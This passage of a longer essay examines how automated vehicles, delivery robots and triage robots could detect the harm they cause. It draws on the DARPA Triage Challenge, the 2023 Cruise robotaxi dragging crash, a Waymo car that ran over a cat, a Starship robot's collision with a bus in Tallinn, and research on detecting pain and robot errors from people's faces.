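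An automated vehicle could do better because its cameras and other sensors may identify what it hit. It could then feed its speed at impact into an injury-risk curve for pedestrians, which plots the probability of an injury against the severity of the blow. *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* derived such curves from in-depth investigations of British collisions, grouping pedestrians and cyclists together. The combined curve is clearly flawed because the risk stays above zero even when the person's change of speed is zero.

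The curve overestimates the risk of any given blow because the investigators mostly studied serious collisions, so the data include few people who got up unhurt. The error is likely to be worst for pedestrians and cyclists, whose minor accidents are the least likely to be recorded. An automated vehicle that relied on the curve would raise too many alarms after light contacts. A fleet that logged every contact could supply the missing harmless cases, but only if somebody checked that the people involved were unhurt.

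### Drones and robot dogs

A robot that can approach a casualty can assess the person instead of inferring injuries from the severity of the accident. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, ran the Triage Challenge to develop such robots, with competitions in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In its systems competition, teams sent drones and ground robots into a staged disaster to find casualties, assess them from a distance and report which ones needed help first.

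*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that the University of Pennsylvania's team, PRONTO, built for the first two years. A drone uses a colour camera by day and a thermal camera at night to find people. Wheeled robots then drive up to each person and take measurements for 10 to 15 seconds.

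| What the robot estimates | Sensor | What the sensor picks up | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | colour camera | slight changes in skin colour as blood pulses through | too little skin or light |
| Heart rate and breathing | radar | tiny movements of the chest | the person moves |
| Breathing | thermal camera | warm air leaving the nostrils | the face is hidden, or the air is near body temperature |
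| Alertness | loudspeaker and microphone | whether the person answers, and makes sense | an injured mouth or throat |

The thermal camera agreed with a sensor on the volunteer's chest about 90% of the time in good conditions. The colour camera did much worse. One neural network that estimated heart rate from video produced signals that looked reasonable, and PRONTO used it in the first year. Later analysis suggested that it tended to give between 72 and 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate was. Such a network will look accurate on calm volunteers but will be wrong about a casualty whose heart is racing from blood loss.

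In the second year, the team switched to radar for heart rate and had the robot ask people to keep still. Radar separates breathing from heartbeat by frequency. Breathing typically moves the chest 6 to 30 times a minute (0.1 to 0.5 Hz). DARPA counts more than 35 breaths a minute as a sign of respiratory distress, so a filter set to the typical range would remove the signal of breathing that fast.

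To find injuries, PRONTO put yes-or-no questions about photographs to a vision-language model, a program trained on images and text together. It also tried two other kinds of image recognition and used whichever worked best for each question. These are the best results on the team's own test images:

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head injury | 84% |
| Eyes open or closed | 81% |
| Torso injury | 75% |
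| Arm injury | 69% |
| Leg injury | 64% |
| Severe bleeding | 51% |

The system did worst on severe bleeding, the most urgent item on the list. Random guessing would be right half the time. Hughes and colleagues had only about 500 made-up casualties to train on, and they blame much of the difficulty on the shortage of data.

### Points for right answers, penalties for wrong ones

At the 2025 event in Perry, Georgia, the robots worked in smoke and darkness on two courses, one modelled on a military transport plane crash and the other on a night ambush. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a perfect first report on a casualty was worth 25 points: 5 for location, 4 each for severe bleeding and respiratory distress, 6 for alertness, 4 for injuries to different parts of the body, and 1 each for heart rate and breathing rate. There were bonuses for speed and for noticing when a casualty's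 condition had changed.

A wrong heart rate carried no penalty, but a wrong answer about bleeding or respiratory distress lost a team 2 points. A team with accuracy $p$ could therefore expect $4p-2(1-p)=6p-2$ points for each such answer, which is positive whenever $p$ is above one-third. If a blank scored nothing, a team above that accuracy would gain by guessing. At 51% accuracy, PRONTO's bleeding detector would have earned about 1 point per casualty while giving a medic almost no information.

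Battelle's team, DART, came first with 728 points, and the University of Maryland's RoboScout came second with 630. Coordinated Robotics came third but received the $300,000 first prize because teams that already had DARPA funding were not eligible (DARPA, 2025). PRONTO came fourth with 483. DART scored 536 in one run and 192 in the other, while RoboScout scored 383 and 247, so the ranking depended heavily on a single run. DART's total is equivalent to about 29 perfect first reports, but DARPA's results list neither a maximum score nor the number of casualties, so the totals can't be converted to percentages.

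For the 2026 final, DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) replaced this system with separate tests, each scored from 0 to 100. The test of finding casualties used the formula

$$S=100\times\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(L_i-0.5\,K_i\right)}{C\,T}\right\}$$

where $C$ is the number of casualties, $T$ is the number of five-second intervals in the run, and $L_i$ and $K_i$ are the numbers of real casualties and false reports by interval $i$. With 20 casualties, a team would gain 5 points for finding one immediately and 2.5 for finding one halfway through. A false report at the start would cost 2.5 points. The test of initial triage worked in the same way, with the penalty applying to casualties that a team put in the wrong category.

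The score for vital signs was the share of all readings that a team got right, to within 5 heartbeats or 3 breaths a minute. A wrong reading scored the same as a missing one, so teams had good reason to send a number even when their sensors had picked up nothing useful, though a real medic might prefer no reading to a wrong one.

### The 2026 final

In the last stage of the final, human medics entered the course 10 minutes after the robots. Tucker (2026) watched RoboScout rehearse for this stage with a mock motorway pile-up involving two dozen casualties. Two drones and three four-legged robots had already photographed and assessed the victims, and pins on the medics' tablets marked them as urgent (red), less urgent (yellow) or dead (black). One robot asked a casualty to move their arms, took pictures, and said that a medic would come soon.

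RoboScout won the final in College Station, Texas, on 13 November 2026, ahead of DART, and took both the $1.5 million grand prize and the $12,500 prize for vital signs. Herschbach (2026), writing for the university, reports no scores or accuracy figures. DARPA's rules required a team to get both heart rate and breathing rate right for at least three casualties to qualify for the vital-signs prize, which is a low standard for a machine meant to sort the wounded.

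The grand prize depended on more than detecting injuries. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights: 25% for finding casualties quickly, 25% for initial triage, 20% for the share of dying casualties whom medics reached in time, and 30% for decisions about evacuation. Teams also earned a 15-point bonus if their machines ran without remote control at least 60% of the time. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the event had "decisively proven" the value of teams of people and machines. However, the scoring compares such teams only with each other, not with medics working alone.

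### Casualties with a script

The casualties were manikins and actors in make-up, so DARPA knew exactly what was supposed to be wrong with each one. Each dying casualty also had a set time after which a medic would be too late. This ground truth is more complete than that of any field study of real crashes, and it allows a fair comparison between teams. But a correct report shows only that a robot recognised the signs the organisers had chosen to simulate.

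The actors' injuries were simulated, so an actor pretending to bleed to death still had the blood pressure of a healthy person. The trials can therefore test whether a robot measures a pulse correctly, but not whether it can infer from the pulse that somebody is bleeding. PRONTO also trained its software to tell manikins from people, because the correct heart rate for a simple manikin is zero. That ability is of no use in a real disaster. A separate DARPA competition asked teams to predict who would need life-saving treatment using recordings from real trauma patients, but those recordings did not involve the smoke, darkness or distance of the trials.

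Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, told Herschbach that its software can make deductions about "both observable and unobservable health states". In the staged pile-up, a medic was cutting the clothes off a manikin with a severed arm when blood spurted from a second wound, which the clothes had hidden, high on the manikin's thigh. Internal bleeding would have stayed hidden even after the clothes were removed.

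The rules of the final define severe haemorrhage as blood flowing outside the body, or blood visible on at least four parts of it. They also give the lowest evacuation priority to anyone who can stand or walk. If the 18-year-old with the injured intestine had been on the course, still standing and breathing normally, a robot would have earned full marks for classing him as non-urgent.

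## What accident investigations found

After an accident, investigators use videos, computer logs and witnesses to find out who was hurt, and can then compare this with what the machine registered at the time. They have done this in unusual detail for a driverless taxi that ran over a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and dragged her along the road.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate, and the firm's report came with a separate, heavily redacted technical analysis. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two documents. Koopman advises readers to assume that both put Cruise in the best possible light.

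### Nine seconds in San Francisco

At about 9:30 pm, the taxi was waiting at a red light with nobody on board, beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green, and a pedestrian stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked across the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

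By then the taxi had been tracking her for over half a minute. Its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The table shows what followed, with times in seconds before or after the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event | The taxi's response |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in view of the taxi's camera | It keeps its speed |
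| −2.0 | She is still against the Nissan | It stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | It speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | She is directly in front | It registers an obstacle, and sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | It classes the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | It keeps braking |
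| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath | |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off, dragging her | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins, because her body is holding the car back | It registers a loss of traction |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip continues | It enters a "degraded" mode and slows down |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops with a tyre on her leg | |

According to the technical analysis, the taxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She survived with severe injuries.

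The car first stopped for a twentieth of a second. Its software then tried to move it out of traffic and park it, which the industry calls reaching a "minimal risk condition". The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and might have gone on for 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped. The software stopped the car only because it treated the slip as a problem with the car's ability to move accurately.

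The technical analysis found no hardware or software fault. The components appeared to work as designed, but the design did not account for a person under the car.

### Which step failed

The taxi detected that something had happened, the first of the five things the robot vacuum cleaner would have had to establish about the cat. It did not detect that the collision involved a living being, so nothing prompted it to assess whether anyone was worse off.

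The taxi last classed the woman correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. It braked because something was in the road ahead, and its software treated any such obstacle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. But this assumption did not affect what the car did after the collision. To diagnose the impact, the software relied on the objects it had been tracking just before, and at that range the car's own body largely hid the woman from its laser sensors. The software classified the impact as something hitting the side of the car. An error in the car's map also contributed to the car moving after the collision.

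The taxi could still have found her during the seven seconds it dragged her. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. On their own, legs at the edge of an image could belong to a bystander, and a slipping wheel could be on wet leaves. Together with a pedestrian who had vanished a few feet away seconds earlier, these signs were strong evidence that someone was under the car, but no component combined them.

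Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, writes that the taxi in essence forgot the pedestrian twice, first when it lost track of her and again when it began to pull over. The technical analysis acknowledges that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. That driver might not have known how badly she was hurt, or even that she was under the car. The taxi could likewise have avoided dragging her without recognising an injury, by staying where it was until it had determined where she was. Koopman recommends making this a condition for any movement after a crash.

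Quinn Emanuel's report states that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver, which Koopman calls "narrowly true". By the same but-for test, the taxi caused the harm from the dragging, whatever the Nissan's driver had done, because the dragging would not have happened if the taxi had stayed still. To measure its own contribution, a machine would need to know how badly the pedestrian was already hurt when it first stopped. Koopman has no doubt that the pull-over made her injuries much worse, but no one can tell from the car's data how much worse.

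### A cat under a waiting car

Scheutz's cat was hypothetical, but a driverless car killed a real one two years after the Cruise crash. The cat, KitKat, lived at a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a car belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, pulled away from the kerb outside the shop and ran over the back half of his body.

Three days later, Waymo confirmed the death of the cat, KitKat. It told Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, that its car had stopped to pick up passengers and that the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Two witnesses disputed this, saying KitKat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds and then walked underneath it.

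Footage from the shop's security camera, which Mission Local (2025) later obtained, supported the witnesses. The cat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off. A woman crouched beside the tyre and tried to get him out, then stepped back, and the car pulled away within seconds. Waymo responded that it had left the woman out of its account because it did not want her to feel blamed. This does not explain why Waymo said the cat darted under a car that was already moving.

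Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that Waymo's cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. She said they immediately forget whatever goes underneath them because they "don't have a memory". The Cruise taxi fits her description fairly well, although it had some memory, since it tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. Her explanation is less certain for KitKat, because it depends on the car having detected the cat in the first place. Waymo did not respond to Mission Local's request to see the car's video, so outsiders can't tell whether the car detected the cat.

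The woman was better evidence that something was under the car than the cat itself was. Someone who crouches and reaches under a car has usually found something there, and a driver who had not seen the cat could have asked her what it was. The car would have had to infer that something was there before it moved, because a two-tonne vehicle's motion sensors barely register running over a small animal.

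### People watching from a distance

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ people who can watch the camera feeds and advise the software. In the Cruise crash, these people recognised almost immediately what the software had missed. Contractors in Arizona had video and sound from the taxi within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. They saw her land on the bonnet, and according to Quinn Emanuel's report, "you could see and hear the bumps".

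If the taxi had waited about three more seconds at its first stop, the contractors would have been connected before it moved, though they would have needed a little longer to make sense of the slightly delayed video. Koopman thinks a short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption to traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticised them for blocking it.

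The contractors' knowledge did little to help the woman. Koopman found no indication that they or Cruise ever called the emergency services, and a bystander's call reached the dispatchers about two minutes after the impact. Twenty minutes after the impact, Cruise classified the crash as a minor collision, based on information from the remote team. Contractors at the scene had noted blood and patches of skin on the road by 10:17 pm, but Cruise did not raise the crash to its most serious category until 11:31 pm. A message stating clearly that the car had moved with the woman under it appeared in the company's crisis chat at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after a team working for Cruise had watched it happen.

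A remote agent did better in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes how a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo agent in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need to be taken to hospital by ambulance.

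The agent in Michigan had less alarming evidence than the team in Arizona, since the girl was able to walk away. The call was still sensible, because watching her walk could not rule out an internal injury. Koopman recommends that remote staff alert the emergency services whenever they have any reason to believe a collision may have injured someone. Such a rule leads to some unnecessary calls but fewer missed injuries, as does a low cut-off in a crash-injury model.

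The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released this account in March 2026, and the account doesn't show whether the car recognised that it had hit a child or only that it had hit something. The distinction matters when there are too many machines for people to watch, because remote staff can assess an accident only if the machine contacts them or they happen to be looking. The machine therefore still has to detect that something went wrong.

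### Passengers hurt inside a bus

A delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, noticed a collision but could not see the people who were injured. At about 6 pm on 26 October 2026, it drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light as a city bus approached. The driver braked sharply, but the bus hit the robot and pushed it along the road. Several standing passengers fell, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. Starship Technologies made and operated the robot, which was delivering for Bolt.

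The injured passengers fell because the bus braked suddenly; the robot never touched them. Contact detection could have registered the blow from the bus, but not the falls inside it. To work out that it might have injured someone, the robot would have had to infer that people were standing on the bus at rush hour and that they would fall when it stopped suddenly. Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) describes footage of passengers falling or being thrown from their seats, recorded by the bus company's camera inside the bus.

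Reports of the accident give different numbers of injured. The bus company, Tallinna Linnatransport (TLT), said "up to nine". MixNews' *Робот уехал, пассажиры пострадали* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of eight or nine, with no details of how badly they were hurt. Other outlets dropped the qualification, and El Cronista reported simply nine. ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, published later the same week, gives further counts.

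| What someone counted | Number | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers hurt, as a first estimate | up to nine | bus company |
| Passengers who said they needed an ambulance | none | bus company |
| Passengers who later complained about their health | one | bus company |
| Accidents with delivery robots and human casualties in the national register | none | Transport Administration |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Someone with a bruised hip may count as hurt without wanting an ambulance, and an accident enters the register only after somebody reports it. It is safest to say that several people fell and up to nine of them were hurt. Nobody has published a medical finding for any of them. Insurance claims may eventually provide a better count, since passengers can claim from the bus's insurer regardless of who caused the accident. None of the counts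 includes the driver, who was too upset to finish his shift.

Starship's staff had to judge the situation from outside the bus. The company's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, told ERR News that it had looked clear to them because the bus had left and they could see no police or rescue vehicles. But the bus had left partly because nobody said yes when the driver asked whether anyone needed help or an ambulance. He and TLT's control centre decided to carry on also because the damage was slight and a stationary bus would have held up rush-hour traffic.

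Starship was therefore relying on the bus's departure, which depended partly on what the passengers had said just after falling. Nobody involved had examined a passenger for injuries that did not hurt yet. The driver's question was still the best test anyone carried out, because the driver could directly ask the people who might have been hurt and the robot could not.

TLT accused the robot of leaving the scene before the police arrived. Starship replied that the robot had contacted the company's office, that staff had moved it to the kerb, and that it had stayed there for about 10 minutes. Both accounts could be true. The police began an investigation, but a month later The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, contained no finding. On 27 November 2026, the entry was still based on press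 reports and linked to no regulator or court documents.

The only published explanation of why the robot crossed on red comes from Starship. Aaviksoo blamed the darkness, an illuminated advertisement behind the signals, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle lights lined up from where the robot stood. According to El Cronista, he also said that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that the lack of approaching vehicles may have influenced its decision to cross.

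### Duties to report an injury

In Estonia, the operator of a delivery robot that has been in an accident must make sure the robot stops and puts nobody in further danger. If someone has been hurt and the operator "is able to recognize this, for example through a camera", the operator must also notify the emergency services, according to ERR News's summary of an interview with Maria Pashkevich, the Transport Administration's head of road safety.

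This condition is reasonable because operators can't report injuries they have no way of knowing about, but it makes the duty depend on how well they detect injuries. A company with better cameras, or more staff monitoring them, would have to report more injuries than a company with neither. By Starship's account, its staff saw no sign of injury, so the duty to notify may never have arisen.

Since 2017, Estonian law has treated whoever possesses a delivery robot as its driver, according to Xataka's *Un robot de reparto provoca un accidente con nueve heridos en Tallin*. It also treats the remote operator of a taxi as its driver. bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* describes a collision in Tallinn in July 2026 in which the legal driver was about 15 km away. A remote operator has the same legal role as a driver at the scene but can't walk over to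 the other vehicle to ask whether anyone is hurt, and may have only a camera view of the outside of a bus.

Cruise had enough information to report the dragging, the worst part of the accident, but left it out of two reports to the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The first was due within a day, and the second came on 11 October. More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company was talking to regulators and the press. Quinn Emanuel's report attributes the first omission to a paralegal with little oversight, but Koopman points out that the company's deputy general counsel and communications director had both approved a draft that did not mention the dragging.

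California's motor vehicle department maintains that Cruise did not disclose the dragging at their first meeting, and that the department learned of it from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, but its report on 2 November included it. Anyone who tested a harm detector against those first two reports would have counted a correct detection of the dragging as an error.

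### The ethical black box

Investigators could reconstruct the Cruise crash to within hundredths of a second because the taxi had stored so much data. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed that robots should carry a recorder like the one in an aircraft, which they call an "ethical black box". Grieman's *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents* describes how RoboTIPS, a research project on robots that interact with people, has put the idea into practice. The recorder stores the robot's inputs, which may be speech, images or brain activity, and what the robot did in response. Its design varies by type of robot. The project has been testing recorders in laboratories and in simulated accidents.

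One of Grieman's examples is a care robot that fails to respond when a frail person falls and calls for help. A loud fan may have drowned out the call, or the robot may have picked up the sound but misinterpreted the words. These failures look the same to an observer but need different repairs. Investigators could distinguish them with a record of what reached the microphone and what words the software recognized, though Grieman notes that people still have to interpret the data. The recorder can help people work out afterwards why a robot missed a harm, but it does not help the robot notice one.

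Grieman writes that the recorder is built to store all the information the robot acts on. The Cruise taxi did not act on the pictures of the woman's legs, so a recorder that kept only the data the car used in its decisions could have discarded the clearest evidence that she was there. The recorder also has to store the data a robot doesn't use, so that investigators can see how it missed someone.

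Even a complete record is useful only to people who can see it. The public learned from a shopkeeper's camera how long KitKat had been under the Waymo car. In Tallinn, a complete record of the robot's inputs would contain nothing about the passengers, because none of its sensors could observe the inside of the bus.

### Why a few cases cannot give a rate

The Cruise crash proves that a car's software can fail to detect a person whose legs are in view of its camera. One accident can't show how often this happens in such crashes.

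To estimate that, we would need to know about the accidents that the machines handled well and the ones nobody noticed. A car that correctly recognises an injury and waits for help attracts less attention than one that drags somebody down the street. An injury that nobody sees, records or reports may attract none. KitKat died in front of people leaving a bar, and the bus in Tallinn had cameras inside and out. Pashkevich similarly warned that the absence of casualties in Estonia's register does not mean that no robot has hurt anyone.

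Companies can supply the number of journeys to compare with the number of accidents. Starship's robots had made 11 million deliveries and covered 24 million km, Aaviksoo said in a news agency report published by Rhein-Zeitung as *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). They had crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times.

One failure in about 4,000 crossings is too little data to estimate the failure rate precisely. If every crossing carried the same independent risk, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700. Even that range is suspect, because the junction came to our attention only after an accident there, which makes the risk look higher than it would at a junction picked at random.

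The count of successful crossings may be too high. Starship has not explained what it counts as a success, so the figure might include robots that crossed on red and reached the other side unharmed because no traffic was nearby. If the bus had stopped just short of the robot, the same passengers might still have fallen, and the robot could have recorded a successful crossing.

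## Reading pain and distress from faces, voices and bodies

Doctors look for pain the way the bus driver in Tallinn looked for injuries, by asking. They often have patients pick a number between 0 and 10. *Beyond the Ladder*, a recent toolkit for hospital staff, confirms that a patient's own report is still the reference standard for those who can communicate. But the numbers are inexact. One person's 6 may be another's 4, and someone who wants to go home may give a lower number than someone who wants morphine. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes the relation between verbal reports and the underlying experience as uncertain.

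### When nobody can or will answer

Infants can't report pain, neither can many people who are sedated or have advanced dementia, and some people choose not to. *A child in pain* notes that people often conceal pain because they are trying to stay in control and behave appropriately. It also separates automatic reactions, such as flinching and most grimaces, from deliberate ones, such as refusing to work. A stoic patient can probably suppress deliberate reactions more easily than automatic ones, which is one reason to look at faces.

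Clinicians use checklists of behaviour to assess pain in patients who cannot describe it. One common scale for toddlers covers the face, legs, activity, crying and how easily the child can be consoled. Carers can also estimate the patient's pain, but *Assessing Pain Research* points out that the patient may be unable to agree with or rebut the estimate.

Some intensive care patients are awake but can't speak, which gives researchers a rare chance to check such a scale. Waydhas, Ull and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral pain scale may not be reliable in awake non-verbal intensive care*, compared a behavioural scale with what these patients reported using eye-tracking equipment. Their title indicates that they came to doubt the scale. This is a problem for machines too, because engineers often use trained observers' judgements as ground truth.

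Machines could still help where people don't check for pain. *SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) reports that regular pain assessments are expensive and that many care homes don't carry them out. A camera could watch residents all day and call a nurse if it detects signs of pain.

### Turning a face into a score

Most automated systems start from the Facial Action Coding System, which divides expressions into numbered muscle movements called action units (AUs). The psychologists Prkachin and Solomon selected the movements that consistently accompany pain and combined them into an index, the PSPI:

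$$\mathrm{PSPI}=AU_4+\max(AU_6,AU_7)+\max(AU_9,AU_{10})+AU_{43}$$

$AU_4$ lowers the brow, $AU_6$ raises the cheeks, $AU_7$ tightens the eyelids, $AU_9$ wrinkles the nose and $AU_{10}$ raises the upper lip. A trained coder, or a program, grades each of these from 0 to 5. $AU_{43}$ is 1 if the eyes are closed and 0 if they are open, so the index runs from 0 to 16. The two movements in each "max" use the same muscle group, and the formula counts only the stronger one.

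Suppose a patient's brow scores 3, the cheeks 2, the eyelids 4 and the upper lip 1, with the nose smooth and the eyes open. The index is 3 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 8. A hearty laugh also raises the cheeks and may close the eyes, so someone laughing without pain could easily score 5. Newer systems learn from whole videos instead of using the formula, but they need examples that somebody has already labelled as pain.

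### Where the labels come from

Researchers have trained and tested most of these systems on a few sets of recordings, which define pain differently.

| Dataset | People | Cause of pain | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster | 25 patients with shoulder pain | moving the shoulder | patients' own ratings, an observer's rating, and coded facial movements |
| BioVid | 87 healthy adults | heat applied to the arm | the temperature |
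| AI4Pain | 65 volunteers | stimuli set by a pain tolerance test | the level of the stimulus |
| University of Regina | 95 older adults, 48 of them with severe dementia | a pain-inducing procedure | trained observers |

The BioVid researchers first found the temperature at which each volunteer began to feel pain and the highest temperature that person could tolerate. They then applied four levels of heat, 20 times each, in random order. If a volunteer got used to the heat, their response to the hottest stimulus would still be labelled "very severe pain". *Pain in 3D* (2025) similarly points out that the intensity of a stimulus need not match either the person's expression or the pain they feel.

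A model that matches the Regina labels has learned to reproduce observers' judgments. If the observers missed pain in a resident whose face hardly moved, the model would score higher by missing it too.

### How accurate the detectors are

*PainFormer* (2025) describes a model trained on 10.9 million samples of faces and body signals. Using BioVid's videos, the model distinguished no pain from the strongest pain 76.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tested it on each volunteer in turn after training it on all the others, so it was never tested on a face it had been trained on. A 2022 system reached 73.2% on the same task with the same kind of test, according to *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*.

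Signals from the body can indicate pain more accurately than facial expressions. With skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, PainFormer reached about 89% on this task. However, fear, exercise and a hot room also make people sweat. BioVid's volunteers sat in a laboratory where little changed except the heat used to cause pain, whereas a care robot's patients would be in less controlled conditions.

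The task also leaves out everything between no pain and the worst pain. On AI4Pain, which has three levels (none, low and high), PainFormer was right 55.7% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time if the levels were equally common. In a later AI4Pain contest that supplied different signals, *Multi-Representation Diagrams for Pain Recognition* (2025) reports 55.2% from skin conductance alone, and *Efficient Pain Recognition via Respiration Signals* (2025) reports 42.2% from breathing alone. *AVPENet* (2026) uses non-speech sounds as well as the face.

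An accuracy of 76% would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a robot with 76% sensitivity and 76% specificity makes 1,000 checks on care home residents, and the resident is in severe pain in 100 of those checks. The robot would raise 76 correct alarms and 216 false ones, so only about one alarm in four would be correct.

Performance usually falls further when the setting changes. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* (El Othmani and Naouali, 2026) lists models with reported average errors of 0.68 to 0.98 when trained and tested on the shoulder patients. A model transferred from the shoulder patients to BioVid had an average error of 2.31. The two datasets label pain differently, so this is only a rough comparison.

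El Othmani and Naouali tried to avoid needing labelled pain data by training a system on 50,000 computer-generated cases and unlabelled recordings of real people. They report 78.3% accuracy on BioVid and 81.5% on 120 newborns. They call the newborn result preliminary, and nobody appears to have replicated it independently. Because the simulated cases contain the facial movements that researchers already associate with pain, the system might still miss a newborn who expresses pain in some other way.

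### Older faces

Wrinkles, weak muscles and the effects of a stroke can change how pain looks on a face. One model for older adults therefore compares each face with a neutral picture of the same person. Taati and colleagues describe it as the best available. According to *LiLAW* (2025), the model scores a painful expression higher than a non-painful one about 79% of the time for people with dementia and 76% for healthy older people. Researchers have been evaluating it in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan, Canada.

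If a resident has constant hip pain, the neutral picture may already show a face in pain, and subtracting it would hide the pain the system was supposed to find. Somebody would have to know that the resident was comfortable when the picture was taken.

To test whether such models work equally well for everyone, Taati and colleagues generated 10,710 pictures of imaginary people in two age groups and five ethnic groups. They found that performance differed substantially between groups, which earlier datasets had been too small and uniform to reveal. None of the pictures shows a real person in pain, so the test can show whether models treat similar-looking expressions unequally, but not whether real people in these groups express pain differently.

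### Watching the bystanders

A robot might also learn that something has gone wrong from the reactions of people who aren't hurt. When a robot drops a tray, people nearby may look round or wince. ERR@HRI, a series of contests that began in 2024, tests whether a program can detect a robot's mistakes from such reactions.

The first contest used recordings of 23 employees talking to a robot coach at work. Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024), in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, labelled the robot's mistakes, such as interrupting, separately from moments when the person seemed awkward for some other reason. Their own model, which the contestants had to beat, correctly classified whether the robot was making a mistake in 71% of the test data. But mistakes took up only about 17% of the time, so a program that never reported one would have scored about 83%. Spitale and colleagues describe their results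 as slightly above chance on measures that correct for this imbalance.

In the second contest, the program also had to raise alarms while a conversation was under way. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, used 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. Their model detected 39.5% of the machine's errors in the test recordings and raised 163 false alarms. Its published scores imply that about one alarm in six was correct. Two teams did better. A basic difficulty for the model was that users didn't react to every error.

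The 2026 contest moved to webcam videos of people at home. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks. In the first, a program analyses the faces of 45 people watching short films and must detect whether each film shows a person or robot failing at something. In the second, 29 people watch films that stop just before the ending, and the program must detect from their faces whether they expect a bad outcome. The organisers' models were close to chance on both tasks. On the second, the model ranked a pair of faces correctly about 56% of the time. All three teams that entered valid models beat the organisers on at least one task.

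Training a model on data from the person it will observe seems to improve its accuracy a great deal. In *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), volunteers wore a neckband with cameras that filmed them from below the chin while they watched similar films. The best model was right 65.8% of the time for people it had never seen, and 84.7% after training on 5% of the new person's own data. The second figure may be too high because the researchers picked the 5% at random from the same viewing session, so the model could have trained on moments just before or after those in the test.

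### Noticing without showing it

People may also notice a mistake and give no sign of it. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) had 40 people talk to a robot that explained recipes and made scripted errors, such as interrupting or making irrelevant comments. After each exchange, the users pressed a button to report whether the robot had made a mistake. These reports served as the ground truth, whereas other studies had relied on outside observers or the script.

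Users marked 27% of the 2,600 exchanges as mistakes. The best model did slightly worse than chance at detecting the mistakes from video of the user, though the same method worked fairly well on short clips of people who looked obviously confused. Janssens and colleagues then showed 20 of the exchanges, without sound, to 17 people. On average they classified 56% correctly, but they would have got 70% by answering "no mistake" every time.

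People may not have needed to frown because they had the button, and a wrong remark about a recipe does little harm. They would presumably react more strongly if the robot crushed someone's finger. Still, a calm face is weak evidence that a machine has done nothing wrong.

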